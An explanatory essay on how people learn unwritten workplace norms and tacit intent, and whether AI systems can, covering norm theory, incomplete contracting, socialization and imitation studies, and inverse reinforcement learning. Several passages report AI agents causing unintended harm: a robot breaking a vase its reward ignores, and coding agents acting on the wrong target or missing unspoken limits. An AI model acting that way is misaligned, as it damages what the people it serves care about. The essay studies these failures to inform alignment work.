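# Learning Unwritten Norms and Tacit Intent: How People Do It and Whether AI Systems Can

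## Unwritten norms, tacit intent and the limits of instructions

An implicit norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow, though nobody has stated it to the person who has to learn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. Newcomers learn such rules by watching, copying, taking part and noticing how others react. AI systems usually get instructions, which leave a great deal out. These omissions matter for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what the people concerned actually value.

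A small firm might have an unwritten rule that nobody writes to a client until that client's account manager has answered. A client's question arrives in the shared inbox, and a supervisor tells a newcomer only to "reply to the client today". If she writes at once, she does exactly what he asked, but she breaks the rule and makes many of her colleagues uncomfortable.

Machines, like people, can absorb norms without being given them as instructions. A language model, an AI system that learns to produce text from an enormous body of writing, has learned a good deal this way about how people behave in offices, though it has not read anything about this firm.

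### Habit, preference, norm and intent

Suppose the newcomer watches for a week before she types anything. Most of the staff deal with their mail before lunch, but nobody would be surprised if a colleague did it at four. This is a habit, something each person does regularly for their own reasons and would keep doing if the others stopped. The account manager likes short messages without attachments. This is one person's preference, and it will no longer apply at the firm once the account manager leaves.

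Preferences can also be widespread without becoming norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, give the example of milk in coffee, which many people take but do not demand that others take. People do demand that everyone queue for the coffee, so queueing is a norm. The rule about the account manager is a norm for the same reason.

Tacit intent is what a person wants from a request but does not say, including its purpose and its assumed limits. The supervisor wants the client not to feel neglected, and assumes that the account manager will have answered by noon and that the newcomer will not quote a price. These assumptions are specific to this request, and tomorrow's request may come with different ones. Tacit intent also determines what to do when the instruction conflicts with the norm. If the account manager still has not answered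 by five o'clock, the literal instruction calls for a reply to the client, but the norm forbids it. A newcomer who understands the purpose phones the account manager with a draft ready.

Norms and other regularities in behaviour can look exactly alike from the outside. If someone watches a team for a week and sees that replies always go out after the account manager's, the team may have a norm, or the account manager may simply get up earlier than everyone else. Each such episode is a demonstration, meaning observed behaviour from which a learner infers how to act, whether or not anyone meant it to teach. Demonstrations alone don't settle which rule is behind them. Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many people stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm.

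### What makes a rule a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers an exact definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Let R be a rule for situations of type S, in which people's interests partly conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large part of that population meets two conditions:

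1. Each of these people knows that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
2. Each prefers to conform to R in such situations, provided that she believes (a) that enough others conform and (b) that enough others expect her to conform. For some people, (b) must include the belief that those others want her to conform and may sanction her.

Bicchieri calls the belief that others will follow a norm an empirical expectation, and the belief that they expect you to follow it a normative expectation. In the firm, an employee holds off writing to the client because she expects her colleagues to hold off and believes they expect the same of her. If she came to believe that everyone else wrote whenever they pleased, she would see no reason to wait. Tooth-brushing is not a social norm in this sense, since people brush their teeth whatever they think their neighbours do. Fair pay does depend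 on expectations about others. Bicchieri would not even try to ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority.

A prisoner's dilemma shows why the conditional preference matters in the theory. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, if both defect they get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm follower instead ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting against someone who cooperates, and last cooperating with someone who defects. So she cooperates if she expects cooperation and defects if she expects defection. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem. The firm's rule plausibly has this structure. Anyone could win a client's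 gratitude with a quick answer, but everyone does better if the client hears one voice, and each is willing to wait as long as the others wait.

A norm can thus exist even where nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri's example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They would have had no reason to hide the repairs unless a norm of reciprocity existed. Mistaken beliefs can also sustain a norm. In the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed in Oregon said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A learner of norms therefore has to find out what people believe about each other, which is much harder than recording what they do.

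Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and the political scientist Barry Weingast define social norms as "community-based evaluations of behavior" in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014). People judge some conduct good and other conduct bad, and expect any representative member of the community to share the evaluation. When conduct settles into a stable pattern that follows these evaluations, Hadfield and Weingast call the result a normative social order. Sanctions can help maintain the pattern. A sanction is any reaction that leaves someone worse off for behaving a certain way, from silence or a frown to exclusion or a fine, and in most groups ordinary members impose sanctions without any official.

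Hadfield and Weingast used a small model in *What is Law?* (2011) to show why the classification has to be shared. Two buyers each pay a price P, period after period, to a seller who can save a cost c by cheating one of them. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for one period. The seller gives a weight δ to money one period away. One buyer's boycott deters the seller only if c is less than δP/(1 + δ), while a boycott by both deters if c is less than 2δP/(1 + 2δ). With a price of 100 and δ at 0.9, the thresholds are about 47 and 64, so a seller who stands to save 55 would be deterred by a boycott from both buyers but not from one. But each buyer has a private idea of what counts as cheating, and neither will join a boycott unless both classify the act the same way and each can rely on the other to do so. In the legal order they model, an identifiable institution announces the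 classes, but in an office nobody does, and members have to work them out from one another. If a newcomer irritates one colleague, that colleague may just be in a bad mood, but if the whole office would react the same way, the newcomer has broken a rule.

These accounts disagree about how much sanctions matter. Bicchieri allows that a group may never enforce some of its norms, and Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition because a community might never have needed any. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises, take a position somewhere in between. They hold that a norm's function is to make people accountable to each other, which makes praise and blame appropriate. It is better to define norms by expectations and treat sanctions as evidence that a norm exists. If norms required sanctions,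 a rule that everybody followed would not count as a norm, and the newcomer's office, where perhaps nobody has written out of turn for years, would have no norm for her to break.

### Why instructions run out

The supervisor could have said more. He could have added "but wait for the account manager", and then "unless the account manager is away", and he would still not have finished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that this is no accident of careless drafting, and they borrow the reasoning from the economics of contracts. There, a principal wants something done and an agent does it for a reward. The machine's counterpart to a contract is its reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number saying how good it is for the agent. Their argument runs, more or less, as follows:

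1. A complete contract, one that fixed the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, would align the agent with the principal perfectly.
2. Nobody can write such a contract, or it would not be worth the cost.
3. Human agents still tend to act sensibly where the contract is silent, because they read implied terms into it, and shared norms and institutions supply those terms.
4. A reward function has gaps of the same kind, for much the same reasons.
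5. A machine with nothing but its reward function has no implied terms to read into it.
6. Therefore any robust solution to the alignment problem must draw on norms from outside the reward function.

Instructions and contracts have gaps for several reasons besides the fact that nobody thinks of everything. Drafting takes effort, and a manual covering every day the account manager might be on a plane would cost the firm more than the mishaps. Some terms, such as "keep the client happy", are useless because no court or other outsider could check whether they were met. The parallel in machines is a goal that no known technique can teach. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and renegotiate, much as designers plan to revise a reward. Precise terms can also do harm. When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, a strong incentive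 on the measurable ones pulls effort away from the rest. If the firm paid newcomers by the speed of their replies, for example, they would put less effort into their other work. A weaker incentive may therefore serve the principal better.

To illustrate the third and fifth steps, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because her contract includes an unwritten term about it. She knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose the job or damage her reputation, and she would feel ashamed in any case.

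Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider adding the missing norms to the machine as hopeless as writing the complete contract, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical supplies for trauma patients, breaking a vase may not matter, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. A human carrier can predict, case by case, what her community would condemn. The machine would need the same ability, along with some reason to act on its predictions. Firing a robot or shaming it in public does not obviously achieve anything. But people also internalize their community's judgement as guilt and shame, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a natural counterpart to this in a machine designed to count it as a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful.

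The conclusion does not quite follow from the first five steps. It also requires that nothing else fills the gaps well enough, and there are at least two other candidates. Designers can revise the reward after each accident, and a machine can stop and ask. Both have obvious drawbacks, since the revision comes after the vase has broken and a machine that asks about everything saves nobody any work. These drawbacks do not rule out either alternative, and designers can weigh them against others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present the conclusion as a conjecture, which seems the right strength for it.

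The fifth step holds for a robot with a reward for boxes, but not for a language model, which was trained on text about vases, clients and account managers and can supply many implied terms unprompted. The earlier steps still hold for both. A complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every pair of input and output, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the space of possible outputs is far too large for that. The contract therefore still has gaps, and the open question is how well a language model fills them.

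In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple-looking request hid a constraint, such as protecting someone's privacy, meeting an accessibility need or avoiding a catastrophe. The best model passed only 48.3% of them. This result dates from February 2026, and language models simulated the test environments, so it doesn't show how well today's best systems would do in a real office. Still, the agents could have discovered the constraints by exploring the environments, which suggests that missing information was not the only problem.

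*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026) tests how language model agents handle unclear instructions. These agents are AI systems built on a language model that take actions over many steps, such as sending messages or editing files. The study covers 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software. Within each family, the surroundings and the correct safe action stay fixed, while the researchers vary how clearly the instruction conveys the intent and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Across five widely used set-ups, vagueness about the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong one. Cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect. A careful employee told to "restart the server" checks twice if one of the servers handles payments, but the agents tended to miss this kind of unspoken limit.

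Unlike general norms, which can be learned from text, local norms have to be learned from the group, and researchers have also begun to test this kind of learning. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer agent observes debates among other agents that know a hidden norm of conversation. It must state what each agent seems to believe the norm is, and how strongly that agent is passing it on and enforcing it, whether by correcting others, refusing to engage or disapproving. This is close to the newcomer's position in the firm, with the large difference that the agent is told in its instructions that there is a hidden norm to find.

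### What a norm learner has to represent

Malle and colleagues ask what a machine would have to store to learn a norm such as the firm's rule. They define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. From this they develop six properties. A norm prescribes, prohibits or permits an action; it applies in particular contexts; it is more or less prevalent in the community; the demand to follow it varies in strength; that strength helps to settle conflicts between norms; and norms are connected in some structure, probably a network with a core of strong or widely agreed ones.

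When people in a preliminary study named the norms that apply in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. Agreement on the eight most common norms for a scene ranged from 94% down to 21%. The study recorded what people say the norms are, which may differ from what they do. But if the 95% figure is roughly right, a learner that applies a norm from one setting in another will usually be wrong.

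A plain list of rules doesn't show how strong each norm is. English has many terms for prohibition, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on how to rank them. Malle and colleagues write a norm as D(A, C), where D runs from 0 for a prohibited action through 0.5 for an optional one to 1 for a required one, with a confidence interval around the estimate to express prevalence. D might be 0.1 for writing to the client before the account manager has answered, and 0.5 or more afterwards. Strength and prevalence usually go together, but when a norm is in decline, people may go on demanding what fewer and fewer of them do. The numbers are useful when norms conflict. If the firm also has a norm that no client waits overnight, and the account manager is ill, the newcomer has to break one norm or the other and needs to know which breach colleagues will mind less.

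Norms also differ in whom they bind. Malle and colleagues treat a person's role as part of the context rather than as a separate property, but they warn against leaving it out. If pupils do one thing in a classroom and the teacher does another, an algorithm that infers values from observed behaviour without considering roles would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules. In the firm, it would make the same mistake about the account manager, who writes to clients every day without waiting for the answer that everyone else has to wait for, and faces no consequences.

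## How people learn the unwritten rules of a workplace

The newcomer at the firm would learn the wrong rule from the account manager, so she first has to work out whom to watch. The obvious choice is people who do the same job, especially those who have been there long enough for others to have corrected them. She then has to decide how closely to copy them and how to interpret her colleagues' reactions when somebody gets something wrong. The research on these steps is uneven, since most studies of offices are case studies or questionnaires, and many of the most careful experiments are on small children.

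### Watching and taking part

In *Social Learning Theory* (1977), the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people learn most of their behaviour by observing others. To imitate a behaviour, an observer has to notice it, remember it, be able to reproduce it and have some reason to do so. In an experiment that Bandura published in 1965, children watched a film in which an adult attacked an inflatable doll and then received a reward, a punishment or neither. Those who saw the punishment imitated the attack less. But when Bandura offered all the children treats for showing what the adult had done, the difference disappeared. All the groups had learned the behaviour, but the children who saw the punishment had less reason to imitate it until they were offered treats.

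Similarly, a newcomer who hears the supervisor tell a colleague off for writing to a client may learn both how to write such a message and why she had better not send it. The experiment doesn't explain how she comes to see the rule as one everybody is supposed to follow, because a child who only wanted to avoid punishment would have behaved the same way.

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger put more weight on taking part. In *Situated Learning* (1991), they describe newcomers who start with real but minor work and gradually take on a more central role in the group. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, started by finishing garments and learned to cut the cloth last. Their early mistakes did little damage, and by the time they began cutting they knew what a good garment looked like. At the firm, a newcomer who proofreads other people's messages for a month will see who writes to whom, and when,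 with no risk of losing a client. Lave and Wenger drew on five ethnographic accounts, of midwives, tailors, naval quartermasters, butchers and recovering alcoholics. These accounts show in detail how apprentices gain access to a practice, but they have no comparison groups, so they can't show that taking part teaches norms better than watching does.

Firms also shape what a newcomer gets to see. In *Toward a Theory of Organizational Socialization* (1979), John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein describe a firm's choices. It can train newcomers together or one at a time, apart from the regular staff or among them, in fixed steps or in no particular order, and with or without a timetable. It can give each newcomer an experienced colleague to follow or leave them without one. It can also build on what the newcomer is already like or try to strip away old habits, as a police academy does. Van Maanen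 and Schein expected a newcomer with an experienced guide to do the job much as it was done before, and one without a guide to have more freedom to change it but nobody to learn the rules from. Their chapter is theoretical, with examples from field studies such as Van Maanen's own among police recruits.

Later researchers tested such ideas with questionnaires. *Newcomer Adjustment During Organizational Socialization* (Bauer et al., 2007) pooled 70 samples of newcomers. Those who had a structured induction, or who made more effort to find things out themselves, tended to have a clearer idea of the job, more confidence and more acceptance by colleagues. These correlations don't show whether asking around helps people fit in or whether people who already fit in find it easier to ask. A clear idea of one's job is also a rather loose proxy for knowing the group's unwritten norms.

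Newcomers seem to learn norms mostly by watching. Ostroff and Kozlowski (1992), in *Organizational Socialization as a Learning Process*, found that newcomers relied more on observing others than on asking supervisors or co-workers. Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information Seeking*, surveyed newly hired accountants and found that they tended to ask about technical matters and learn most other things by watching. Miller and Jablin (1991), in *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry*, offer the plausible reason that asking questions is socially risky. A newcomer can ask how the shared inbox works without embarrassment, but she may sound timid or presumptuous if she asks whether she is allowed to write to clients, so she drops a hint, jokes about it or waits to see what others do.

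A newcomer's colleagues might not be able to explain the unwritten rules. *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 1985) divides a group's culture into three levels: what a visitor can see and hear, the values that members state, and the assumptions they take so much for granted that they rarely mention them. At a computer company where Schein consulted, people constantly interrupted and argued with each other in meetings. He saw this as a fault and tried to get them to listen. He later concluded that they assumed an idea could not be trusted until it had survived an argument. The evidence for the deepest level is largely interpretation of this kind by a consultant with unusual access, and another observer might have reached a different conclusion from the same meetings.

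### Copying more than the task needs

Suppose everyone at the firm copies the account manager into every message and leaves two blank lines above the client's name. One habit may be a norm and the other an accident of somebody's template. A newcomer who can't tell which is which can imitate both, as children tend to do.

Psychologists call it over-imitation when a child copies an action that contributes nothing to the result, such as tapping a box before opening it. In a stricter sense, the term covers only copying that neither the task nor any norm requires. A child who taps the box may think that tapping is part of how it is supposed to be opened. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) point out in *Why do children overimitate?* that "over-imitation" would then be a misnomer. The child may know that tapping doesn't help open the box and do it to follow a rule, just as a footballer follows the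 rules by not carrying the ball into the goal, even when that would be quicker.

A child may copy the tapping because she believes the box won't open otherwise, because she wants to be like or please the adult, or because she takes the tapping to be a rule of the activity. To distinguish between these reasons, Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative*, had children watch a puppet leave out the unnecessary action. Children objected, even when the puppet had already achieved its goal. If they had thought the action was necessary for the result, seeing the puppet succeed without it should have changed their minds. A wish to please the adult explains why a child performs the action herself, but not why she objects when a puppet leaves it out.

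Keupp and colleagues varied how an adult introduced the action. They tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds on three games, each with a useful action and a useless one on a separate piece of apparatus. For half the children, the adult first showed the effect, such as a ringing bell, and then performed the whole sequence under a made-up name, "daxing". For the others, she skipped the preview and said only that she was, for example, ringing the bells. After the child's turn, a puppet played twice, once with the useless action and once without it. Children in both groups often copied the useless action. They protested only when the puppet left it out, and they protested more in the "daxing" group. Children in that group also called the omission a mistake when the adult asked them about it.

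In a later experiment, Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, kept the demonstration the same and changed the request. Thirty-two children watched an adult "dax" by performing a useless action before, for example, uncovering a puzzle piece. They copied the useless action in 74% of trials when she asked them to dax, but in only 29% when she asked them to find a puzzle piece. In some of those latter trials, the children explained that they were in fact daxing. Another 30 children watched a puppet skip the useless action. Seven of the 15 who had heard the puppet say it was going to dax protested at least once, compared with two of the 15 who had heard it say it was only going to collect a puzzle piece.

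The samples are small, but the findings fit the idea that a child can remember two versions of what she saw, the short way to get the result and the full way to do the activity, and use whichever suits the situation. An office newcomer needs the same skill. For example, the blank lines may belong in a letter to a client but look absurd in a note to a colleague at the next desk.

The drawbacks of copying have a less consistent effect. In another study by Keupp and several colleagues, *Rational over-imitation* (2016), preschoolers took material costs into account and copied useless actions selectively. But Keupp and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which children kept copying under time pressure and in a race, even though copying could lose them the game and the adults had told them not to do anything "silly".

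Norms probably don't explain all of this copying. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. This looks more like a general policy of copying first and dropping the useless parts later. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, suggest that people both follow norms and use this copy-first policy. The 89 preschoolers in their study had seen one person help a victim and another do harm. They copied the two equally at first, and favoured the helper only after learning that the task had more than one solution. So when people know only one way to do something, they may copy whoever shows it to them, and become more selective about whom they copy once they know other ways.

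Copying others closely makes sense for someone who is new. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* describes the argument from theorists of cultural evolution that close copying gives people quick access to conventions and rituals, which have no visible function and which nobody could work out by practising alone. People who copy this way also pick up some useless behaviour.

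### Copying one's own group

In one large field experiment, adults copied people from their own group more exactly than they copied others. *High-Fidelity Social Learning* (Macera, 2026) reports that a charity in Chile hired 400 people for half a day to listen to recordings of its fundraisers talking to passers-by. For each of four recordings, the workers guessed how many passers-by out of 100 the fundraiser would persuade to become regular donors. They then saw the average guess of some earlier workers and could revise their own. The researchers randomly varied whether these earlier workers came from the listener's own university or college, a prestigious one, a low-ranking one, or no named institution.

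The measure of copying was the share of the gap that a worker closed. With a first guess p₁, a revised guess p₂ and a message m, it is

(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − m).

Someone who guessed 50, saw an average of 30 and moved to 40 scores 0.5. Someone who moved all the way to 30 scores 1, which counts as an exact copy. Exact copies made up 2.8% of the answers when the message named no institution and 15.6% when it named the worker's own. Naming the prestigious or the low-ranking institution made no detectable difference.

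In *High-Fidelity Social Learning*, about the same share of workers kept their original guess whether the message named their own institution (31%) or none (29%). But nearly 30% of answers overshot the message or moved away from it when it named no institution, compared with about 11% when it named the worker's own. Naming the worker's institution seems to have affected how precisely people followed the message more than whether they responded to it.

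The paper attributes the effect to feeling rather than calculation. The effect was concentrated among workers who described themselves as sentimental, and a small bonus for accuracy did not detectably weaken it, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest change. Copying the messages exactly also did little for accuracy, because they were off by about ten points on average.

This may not apply to an office, because the shared organisation was a place of study and the workers copied a number rather than a norm. The researchers also registered their plan after data collection had begun, though they say none of them had yet downloaded the data. The result is good evidence that membership makes people copy information more exactly, but only suggestive evidence about conduct.

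A small model in the paper shows why groups might come to favour exact copying. In each period, a member learns from others with probability s and otherwise tries things out alone, which succeeds with probability µ and yields one unit of knowledge. Copying yields f, the fraction of knowledge that survives transmission. Starting from nothing, a group of lone learners averages µ after one period, while a group that also copies averages (1 − s)µ + sf, so copying helps only if f is greater than µ. If µ is 0.4 and half of the members copy, accurate copying (f = 0.7) gives an average of 0.55, but inaccurate copying (f = 0.3) gives 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 they would average without copying. The more a group copies, the more it gains from each improvement in accuracy.

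A 1995 study of 36 pizza stores by Darr and colleagues, reviewed in *High-Fidelity Social Learning*, found that know-how passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, although all of them belonged to one franchise. Shared systems or managers could explain this without any special urge to copy. Kane (2010) tested copying more directly in an experiment where groups of three students learned to fold origami from other groups. Students who had been told that both groups belonged to a larger one copied more, mainly because they paid more attention and asked more questions.

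### What a reaction adds

Copying others lets the newcomer handle situations she has already seen. In a new situation, or after a mistake, she can use other people's reactions as a guide. Using someone else's emotional reaction to decide how to act in an uncertain situation is called social referencing, and it begins in infancy.

Sorce and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, placed one-year-olds on a "visual cliff", a platform with an apparent drop of 30 cm beneath a sheet of safety glass. Each infant's mother stood on the far side with a fixed expression. Of the infants whose mothers showed joy, 74% crawled across, compared with 73% for interest, 11% for anger and none for fear.

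The figures from this famous study are less reliable than its fame suggests. Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues (2008), in *When Infants Take Mothers’ Advice*, note that a later attempt with a slightly lower drop failed to replicate the result, as 63% of infants stayed put even when their mothers looked pleased. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, add that 11 of the 17 infants in the fear condition went over the edge before retreating, and would have fallen without the glass. Each infant had one trial, and 40% of those tested dropped out.

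Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues ran a better test with 24 infants aged 18 months and a walkway that could tilt to any angle. They first found out which slopes each infant could manage. Then the mothers encouraged or discouraged their children in whatever way came naturally. The infants walked down safe slopes and refused risky ones whatever their mothers said. They followed advice only on slopes at the limit of their ability, where they couldn't tell for themselves whether it was safe to walk. In a follow-up that Karasik and colleagues describe, infants in slippery shoes became unsure of shallow slopes too, and began to follow their mothers' advice there.

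Other people's reactions thus seem to matter most when learners lack the information to judge for themselves, as newcomers to an office do in nearly every situation. But unlike a slope, which is risky whatever anyone thinks of it, writing to the client too early is risky only because of other people, so their reactions are a large part of what makes waiting a rule.

Adults can work out an unfamiliar norm from how a group responds when someone breaks it. Hareli, Moran-Amir and colleagues, in *Emotions as signals of normative conduct*, found that participants identified the norm more accurately when the group reacted with anger than when it reacted with sadness or no emotion. The participants apparently inferred from the emotion how the group had judged the behaviour, and from that judgement what the norm was.

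A newcomer can learn things from her colleagues' emotions that she could not learn from their behaviour alone. If one colleague writes to a client early and three others are annoyed, she learns that the three noticed, hold him responsible and think he should have waited. If they were sad instead, she would learn that something had gone badly, but not that anyone was to blame.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the newcomer thinks waiting is equally likely to be a norm or just a habit. She expects colleagues to wait on 98% of days if it is a norm and on 90% if it is a habit. Seeing them wait on one more day raises her confidence in the norm from 50% to only about 52%. She also expects an early message to annoy people 60% of the time if there is a norm and 10% of the time if there isn't. Seeing one such message cause annoyance would raise her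 confidence from 50% to about 86%. But she may wait a long time to see this happen if her colleagues rarely send early messages.

Different emotions may also point to different kinds of norm. *Emotions as guardians of group norms* (2019) links observers' anger to inferences about violations of people's autonomy, and disgust to inferences about violations of purity. A learner who can tell anger from disgust gets a hint about what the rule protects, and therefore which other actions it might cover.

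How well people learn norms from others' emotional expressions varies by country. *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* (Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess, 2015) compared participants in Germany, Israel, Greece and the United States. Anger was the strongest sign of a violation in all four countries, but participants in Germany and Israel saw the expressions as more intense and learned the norm better. Greek participants were relatively good at recognizing sadness as a sign of a probable violation.

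### How a rule becomes one's own

By Bicchieri's definition, a person can follow a norm purely because others follow it and expect her to. Many people also feel that they ought to follow it, even when nobody is watching. How this feeling develops is unsettled. *I Know I Should*, a summary by Leibo, Levine and colleagues of talks given at a 2025 conference, leaves open whether general learning abilities are enough to produce it or whether people have mental mechanisms dedicated to norms.

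One account traces social norms to joint work. When two people do something together, each has to adapt to what she expects the other to do, and these expectations soon become obvious to both. Neither then wants to disappoint the other. Once the newcomer has been at the firm for a few weeks, the account manager plans her mornings on the assumption that the newcomer will wait before writing. If the newcomer wrote early, she would let down someone who was relying on her. John Michael, Luca Tummolini and their colleagues cite a range of experiments in which joint action makes people more willing to persist, and suggest that this sense of commitment is the basis of social norms.

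In the same summary, Jordan Theriault and colleagues make a different argument, that an agent must let others influence it in order to influence them. If it sets aside its own goals for a while and becomes predictable, it can learn how its partner responds. On this view, a newcomer who conforms at first loses less than it seems, because once her conduct is steady, she can more easily trace a change in a colleague's manner to the one thing she did differently.

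Another sign that a learner has accepted a rule is that she applies it to others, as the children did with the puppet. She may still not follow it strictly herself. Keupp and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a child copied the useless action and how often she protested when the puppet skipped it, though with 15 children in each group they could easily have missed one. Similarly, the person in an office who complains most about early replies may send a few herself. Newcomers rarely have the standing to complain, so a firm may take months to find out whether they regard its rules as binding or are merely being careful.

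### Where newcomers go wrong

Cues are easy to misread. Even Schein, an expert on culture, took as rude what the people in the room considered a search for the truth. Silence is even harder to interpret. An infant may take a parent's silence as permission to keep crawling, but silence in an office can mean approval, indifference or a complaint that will come up at the next review. A newcomer from a country where people show anger more openly may miss a raised eyebrow that her colleagues consider a clear rebuke.

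Inexperience also makes good advice harder to use. In the work on slopes that Karasik and colleagues review, one-year-olds who had just begun to walk went over the edge of an impossibly steep 50-degree slope on 75% of trials when their mothers encouraged them, and on more than half when their mothers told them not to. Infants of the same age with months of crawling experience refused to go. The new walkers could see and hear their mothers, but they didn't know their own limits well enough to tell when to listen. New employees may have a similar problem if they don't yet know which decisions are delicate, although experiments on infants can't establish that.

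Sometimes the way work is arranged keeps newcomers from seeing the rules in practice. Lave and Wenger describe trainee butchers in American supermarkets who spent much of their time at a wrapping machine in a separate room, where they couldn't watch experienced butchers cut meat. A newcomer who works from home may have a similar problem, because she reads her colleagues' messages without seeing their faces.

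Groups also hide rules on purpose. *Management and the Worker* (Roethlisberger and Dickson, 1939) describes 14 men who wired telephone equipment at the Hawthorne Works near Chicago while an observer sat in the room. The men shared an idea of a proper day's work and held their output to it, although the company's pay scheme rewarded them for producing more. Anyone who worked too fast was a "rate-buster" and might get a sharp punch on the arm. Anyone who told a supervisor something that could harm a workmate was a "squealer", and this rule against telling helped protect the limit on output. The men also adjusted the figures they reported to make production look steady from day to day, so a manager who relied on those figures would not have seen that the men were limiting their output.

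## Inferring values from observed behaviour

Suppose the firm puts a machine in the newcomer's place and trains it on a month of email logs. The simplest method is imitation, in which the machine learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, by copying what the staff did in similar situations. When a client has written and the account manager hasn't answered, the staff wait, so the machine waits too. This works until something happens that isn't in the logs. If the account manager falls ill, the machine may leave the client without an answer for a week, because the logs only show staff waiting.

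Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for what the staff were trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward function and the machine works out how to collect as much reward as possible. IRL goes the other way. Demonstrations go in, a reward function comes out, and the machine uses it to plan in situations that the demonstrators never faced. A typical method has five steps:

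1. Designers describe the setting: the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation.
2. They choose features that the reward might depend on, such as whether the client has an answer and whether two people have given the client different answers. The reward is often a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights.
3. They assume a behavioural model, which predicts how a person with any given weights would act.
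4. An algorithm searches for the weights that make the observed behaviour most likely.
5. The machine plans with those weights, choosing the actions that lead to the most reward in total.

If the machine infers from the logs a small penalty for slow answers and a large one for conflicting answers, it can cope when the account manager is ill. It can ask her deputy to approve a draft, which avoids both penalties, even though nobody in the logs did this.

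A machine can learn to do a task well by watching an expert, even if the reward function it infers is wrong. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, though it may never recover that function. But Skalse and Abate stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that someone who uses IRL to find out what people want, rather than to copy a skill, needs the inferred preferences to be the real ones.

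### A formula for imperfect choices

People don't always do what is best by their own lights, so most behavioural models allow for mistakes. The usual one is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value).

P(action) is the probability that a person takes the action in a given situation. The value is the total reward she can expect if she takes it and acts well afterwards. The function exp is the exponential, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each exp(β × value) by the sum of these terms over all available actions gives probabilities that add up to 1. β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high β she picks the best action almost every time. The model predicts fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

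With only two actions, waiting and writing, the formula becomes

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)),

where d is how much more waiting is worth than writing. If d is 2 and β is 1, an employee waits 88% of the time. A machine that compares this hypothesis with the hypothesis that she doesn't care (d = 0, so she waits half the time) learns quickly. If it starts out thinking the two equally likely and sees her wait five days running, it becomes about 94% confident that she cares.

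But an employee with d = 1 and β = 2 also waits 88% of the time, because the formula depends only on the product of β and d. She cares half as much about waiting as the previous employee but chooses more carefully. Logging more ordinary days won't distinguish the two. This is harmless if the machine acts for only one employee, because doubling all her values doesn't change their order. It matters if the machine has to weigh her wishes against a colleague's, or against a reward that a designer wrote by hand.

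### Why behaviour underdetermines values

The trouble goes beyond scale, because many different reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, this set always includes the function that assigns zero to every outcome, since every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell proposed preferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule excludes the zero function but adds no evidence about the person.

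For the firm, the plausible candidate rewards are the worrying ones. A reward for consistent answers and a reward for handling mail in order of seniority could both explain a month in which everyone waited for the account manager. The two would lead to different behaviour only when she is away.

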